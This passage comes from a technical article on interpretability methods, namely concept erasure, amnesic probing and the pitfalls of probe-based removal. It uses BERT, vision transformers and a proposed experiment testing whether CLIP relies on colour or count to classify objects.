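LEACE made the worst-group score much worse, even though removing a misleading background should help. The reason may be the one the fruit example suggests. Most waterbirds in the dataset appear over water, so erasing the background from the vectors can also remove much of what separates waterbirds from landbirds. The table does not show which group did worst after each edit, so this explanation is untested. LEACE and SPLINCE have identical scores, as the theorem of Holstege and colleagues predicts for a retrained linear classifier.

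For the last row, Pont and Garth first trained a transformation of the vectors so that erasing the background would remove less information about the bird, then applied LEACE. Accuracy rose well above its original level, so the original vectors already contained information about the birds in a form that the first classifier did not use well. But the transformation changes more than the background, so the result shows what a classifier can do with reorganised vectors and is a poor guide to what the original classifier relied on.

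Retraining a classifier after erasure causes a similar difficulty. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of how unequally the classifier treated men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but raised the inequality to 0.158. A test of whether CLIP relies on yellow to recognise lemons should therefore keep CLIP's original class vectors, because a retrained classifier could learn to use other information instead.

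## What would a drop in accuracy after removal show?

If a classifier recognises fewer lemons after researchers remove colour from an encoder's vectors, the edit has damaged something the classifier needs. This may be colour, but the edit may also have removed information about shape by accident, or made the vectors so unusual that later layers no longer process them properly. If accuracy doesn't fall, the classifier may not use colour, a copy of the colour information may have survived, or the remaining cues may have been enough.

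Control experiments can distinguish between some of these explanations, but most of these controls come from research on language models. A limited search found no study that removes both colour and count from one vision encoder, applies matched controls and measures how well the encoder classifies objects.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Amnesic Probing* that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at that task. They tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words, by removing one grammatical property at a time from its final vectors. To remove a property, they used INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the property and deletes the directions the classifier uses. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

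The control was to remove the same number of random directions. In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 5.26 points |
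| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 44.16 points |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 27.73 points |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 9.42 points |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | −0.46 points |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | −0.46 points |

Removing grammatical relations from BERT's vectors lowered accuracy the most, by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82. The vectors have only 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 of them leaves little information of any kind. Removing broad parts of speech lowered accuracy by only 32 points, but random removal accounted for almost none of that fall.

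For example, a probe can read phrase boundaries from BERT, but BERT doesn't seem to use them at this stage. A linear probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. Removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy and barely changed the probabilities it gave to other words. BERT may still use phrase boundaries earlier, since removing them from some middle layers did some harm when it had to guess hidden words.

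Elazar and colleagues used a second control to check whether INLP had removed more than the intended property. They added the correct value of the property to each edited vector and fine-tuned the output layer. For broad parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.26%, so the missing property was enough to explain the drop. For grammatical relations, it rose only to 73.78%, which suggests that the edit had removed other information too. Recovery is weaker evidence than failure to recover, because the model can use the added labels to make up for losing other information correlated with them.

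They also split the results by type of word. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about broad parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. After random removal, accuracy was 83.5% on determiners and 38.9% on nouns. An average over all words would have hidden this difference.

Removing the same number of random directions may not change the vectors as much as removing the colour directions does, which weakens the random-direction control. Nine random directions out of 768 contain on average 9/768, or about 1.2%, of the variation between vectors. If nine colour directions contained 5%, removing them would remove about four times as much variation. A fairer control would match the mean squared change as well as the number of directions.

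A single random draw may also be unrepresentative. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared one direction in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, with 100 random directions. Intervening along the tested direction had an effect 38.3 standard deviations above the average for the random ones. Yet the tested direction predicted which of two kinds of problem the model had received with only 54% accuracy, while single random directions averaged 82.5%. A researcher who chose a direction by how well it predicted the kind of problem would have missed this one.

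### Damage to a classifier that never used the concept

Even a drop much larger than the random control's does not necessarily show that the model uses the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use features of the main task even when it could predict the concept perfectly from the concept's own features. Deleting the probe's direction then lowers accuracy on the main task.

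An example with four fruits shows how this happens. The first number in each vector is positive for elongated fruit and negative for round fruit. The second is positive for yellow and negative for green.

| Fruit | Original vector | After deleting the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe banana | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Unripe banana | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Lemon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Lime | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

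A classifier that answers "banana" when the first number is above zero gets all four fruits right without using colour. A colour probe could likewise get all four right using only the second number. But many training methods tend to find the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples. The nearest fruit is 1 away from the boundary if the probe uses only the second number, while all four fruits are √2, or about 1.41, away if it uses the direction (1, 1), so training gives the probe that direction.

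Deleting colour makes the ripe banana and the lime identical. The classifier must get one of them wrong, so its accuracy falls from four out of four to three out of four. A researcher could easily conclude that the classifier had relied on colour.

LEACE, which uses covariances instead of a trained probe, would leave the first number unchanged here because shape and colour are uncorrelated across these four fruits. In ordinary photographs most bananas are yellow, so shape and colour are correlated and LEACE would change the first number too.

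Kumar and colleagues found this kind of damage in real text classifiers. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help it learn the task. One classifier was trained to detect whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". The researchers then applied INLP, using data in which the concept and the correct answer were correlated to different degrees. Whenever there was any correlation, INLP eventually reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

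Amnesic probing would have led researchers to conclude wrongly that these classifiers used the concept. The random-direction control would probably not have prevented the mistake, since random directions are unlikely to match the task features that the probe picked up.

Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy starts to fall does not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset where the concept and the answer agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier depended more on the concept when accuracy started to fall than it had before the removal. INLP had mixed the concept into the features the classifier used.

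The proofs cover INLP and a method that trains the network against a probe. Kumar and colleagues suspect that other methods based on probes fail in similar ways. They recommend applying any removal method to a classifier known not to use the concept, and checking that the method doesn't make the classifier start using it.

They also propose a measure that compares the classifier with one that doesn't use the concept, on examples that break the usual pattern. If a is the accuracy of the classifier being tested on these examples and a* is that of the comparison classifier, the measure is

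ψ = |1 − a/a*|.

For example, if a classifier recognises 60% of oddly coloured fruit and one trained without useful colour information recognises 80%, ψ is 0.25. This measure could provide a check on a removal experiment because it doesn't require editing vectors.

### When accuracy does not fall

Later layers can reconstruct a concept after it is removed from an earlier one. In the version of the task where BERT could see the words, Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from one of the first seven layers at a time. Probes on later layers still came within 5.7 to 12.7 points of their normal accuracy. Unchanged word predictions would therefore have been little evidence that BERT didn't need parts of speech.

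The edit may also be made at the wrong layer. In the vision transformer that Huang and Chang trained to count, probes could read the number of objects from the class token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers. But replacing the token with one from an image with a different number of objects changed the answer only when the replacement was made in the final layers. The researchers suggest that attention was still adding information about the number to the token in the middle layers. If so, erasing count from the token there might have no effect, even though the network's only task was to count.

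Another possibility is that the classifier normally uses colour but can do without it. Consider these invented accuracies for a set of fruit:

| | Colour kept | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear shapes | 80% | 79% |
| Blurred shapes | 60% | 35% |

Removing colour lowers accuracy by only 1 point when the shapes are clear, because shape is usually enough to identify the fruit, but by 25 points when the shapes are blurred. Testing only clear images would suggest that the classifier hardly uses colour.

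If researchers retrain the classifier after the removal, it may also come to rely more on other cues. "A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma", the 2023 paper that introduced UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two misleading cues, warns that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

### Removing a cue at successive layers

Wang and Lu used UrbanCars and Waterbirds to study how the effect of removal depends on the layer. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on each dataset. In Waterbirds, the cue was the land or water behind the bird. In UrbanCars, the models had to tell urban cars from country cars, and the cues were the background and a second object that usually appeared with that type of car.

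For each image, the researchers made a matched copy without the original cue. They pasted the same bird or car onto the opposite kind of background, or left out the second object. They then replaced the vectors at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time.

The researchers define a cue's *withdrawability* as the share of its effect on the class score that this removes. They say a cue has "locked in" once its withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for at least three layers in a row. Depth in the table runs from 0% at the first tested layer to 100% at the last.

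| Dataset and network | Image–cue pairs that lock in | Median depth of lock-in | Middle half of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% | 54–69% |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 93.1% | 57% | 50–65% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% | 57–75% |
| UrbanCars, vision transformer | 89.4% | 62% | 54–71% |

In the vision transformer trained on Waterbirds, lock-in typically occurred around the seventh of the 12 layers. After that point, replacing the background patches barely changed the class score.

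This is direct evidence that a removal can miss a cue the classifier uses. Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which changing the cue in the image lowered the class score by at least 0.5. Every cue in the table therefore affected the classifier, yet for most of them a local replacement in the later layers would have suggested that they didn't. Because of this selection, the percentages can't show how often classifiers rely on backgrounds in general.

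The controls suggest the pattern is specific to the cue. It did not appear when the researchers used another background of the same kind, or when they replaced random patches elsewhere. Replacing a wider area delayed lock-in but did not prevent it.

The researchers never replaced the class token, so part of the effect in the vision transformers could be that the cue had moved there. This can't explain the ResNet results, because a ResNet has no class token. For backgrounds, the matched copies usually replaced one cue with its opposite, so the experiment measured the effect of changing water to land, not of having no background cue. When the researchers chose the new background without regard to the correct answer, the order in which images locked in was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

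The cues in this study are backgrounds and objects, so the depths may not apply to colour or count. Researchers could adapt the method to colour by pairing a yellow banana with a green copy and replacing the banana's patches. The method suits count less well, because replacing patches to change the number of objects would also remove objects.

### An experiment on colour and count

To compare the two concepts, researchers could use one encoder, such as CLIP, and keep its original class vectors. They would first need images in which class, colour and count vary independently, because an eraser can't separate "yellow" from "lemon" if every lemon is yellow. Similarly, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that when every bird of one type appears on the same kind of background, the training labels fit a rule based on the background just as well as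 one based on the bird.

For example, 20 classes, five colours and five counts give 500 combinations, and 40 images of each would make 20,000. Most would have to be rendered or edited, since photographs of unusual combinations, such as seven blue lemons, are rare. The size and spacing of the objects should also vary, so that a higher count doesn't always mean a larger total area.

The researchers would use these images to fit the erasers, but they would also need ordinary photographs to measure accuracy. A classifier that relies on colour may do better on yellow lemons and worse on blue ones, and these effects could cancel out in a balanced set.

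The experiment would then have five steps:

1. Before removing anything, decide which classes are diagnostic for colour and which are diagnostic for count. Lemons might belong to the first group and dog sleds to the second. Choosing the groups after seeing the results would make the test circular.
2. Erase colour from the final image vectors and measure accuracy on the colour-diagnostic classes and on the others.
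3. Start again from the original vectors, erase count, and measure accuracy on the count-diagnostic classes and on the others.
4. For each concept, repeat the test with many random removals that match the concept removal in the number of directions and in mean squared change.
5. Train probes on the edited vectors to check whether the target concept is gone and whether shape, object class and the other concept are still there.

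Editing the final vectors prevents later layers from reconstructing the concept, but it tests only the last step of classification. To test whether the model uses the concept earlier, for example to separate a fruit from its leaves by colour, the researchers would have to erase it at successive layers and probe every layer that follows.

### A worked example

All the accuracies in this table are invented. The excess drop is the accuracy after random removal minus the accuracy after concept removal.

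| Concept and classes | Intact | Concept removed | Random removal | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, diagnostic classes | 80% | 68% | 78% | 10 points |
| Colour, other classes | 80% | 77% | 78% | 1 point |
| Count, diagnostic classes | 80% | 76% | 79% | 3 points |
| Count, other classes | 80% | 77% | 79% | 2 points |

Removing colour lowers accuracy by 12 points on the diagnostic classes, which are those that colour helps to identify. A random removal of the same size lowers it by 2 points, leaving a difference of 10. The same difference is 1 point for classes that colour doesn't help to identify, so the colour-specific drop is 9 points.

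For count, the initial drop is 4 points, but the count-specific difference is only 1 point, because the excess drop is 3 points in the diagnostic classes and 2 in the others.

This calculation assumes that accidental damage affects both groups of classes equally. If lemons and limes have more similar vectors than cars and ships, the same damage will make the model confuse the two fruits more often than the two vehicles. The researchers should therefore choose groups with similar accuracy before removal and similar losses under random removal, as in the table.

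The differences also have sampling error. The standard error is about 1.9 points if each group has 2,000 photographs and the four accuracies in each difference are treated as independent. The result for colour is almost five times this standard error. The 95% interval for count runs from about −2.6 to 4.6 points, so the experiment would not rule out a modest reliance on count. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would require about 27,000 photographs per group. The actual standard error would usually be smaller than these estimates, because the same photographs appear before and after each removal.

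### Checking the explanation

A difference of 9 points could still come from damage to object identity if that damage is worse in the diagnostic classes. Applying the same colour eraser to the vectors of grey copies of the photographs would help check this. The grey copies have no visible colour, so the eraser should harm them much less than the colour versions. If the excess drop were just as large, the loss of visible colour could not explain it, and the eraser might instead have removed information about shape or canonical colour.

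The researchers could also run the sanity check of Kumar and colleagues by training a new classifier on the same encoder's vectors, using images in which every class appears equally often in every colour. If this classifier had learned to ignore colour, the eraser should lower its accuracy no more than a random removal does. If the eraser lowered accuracy by about 9 points more than a random removal here too, the original result would probably reflect damage to information other than colour.

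The experiment should also be able to detect reliance when it exists. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that ResNet-18 networks relied mostly on the object when a colour shortcut was weakly correlated with the class, and more on the shortcut as the correlation increased. Researchers could apply colour removal to networks like these, and the excess drop should be larger for the ones that depend more on colour. If the excess drop were the same for all of them, a small drop in CLIP would be weak evidence that CLIP doesn't rely on colour.

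The table lists the main possible outcomes and the conclusion that each would support.

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The excess drop is larger in diagnostic classes, and the checks find no other damage | The classifier relies on the concept for those classes, at the layer tested |
| The excess drop is similar in both groups | The removal probably damaged information that many classes need |
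| The excess drop is larger in diagnostic classes, but probes also lose shape or object identity | The cause is unclear, and the experiment needs a more selective removal |
| Concept and random removal do equal harm, but a probe can still recover the concept | The removal was incomplete, so reliance remains possible |
| There is no excess drop in clear images, but there is one when shapes are blurred | The classifier can use the concept when other evidence is weak |
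| There is no excess drop in either case, the concept is no longer recoverable, and the interval is narrow | Any reliance at this layer is too small to matter much for these images |
| Accuracy falls for usual colours or counts and rises for unusual ones | The classifier relies on the concept even when it is misleading |

Even clear results for both concepts would not establish that colour is nine times as important as count, because the two differences come from different groups of classes and from edits of different sizes. Elazar and colleagues similarly decline to rank grammatical properties because they had removed different amounts of information for each. The researchers could make the comparison fairer by including classes for which both colour and count are diagnostic, and by reporting how accuracy changes as they remove more of each concept.
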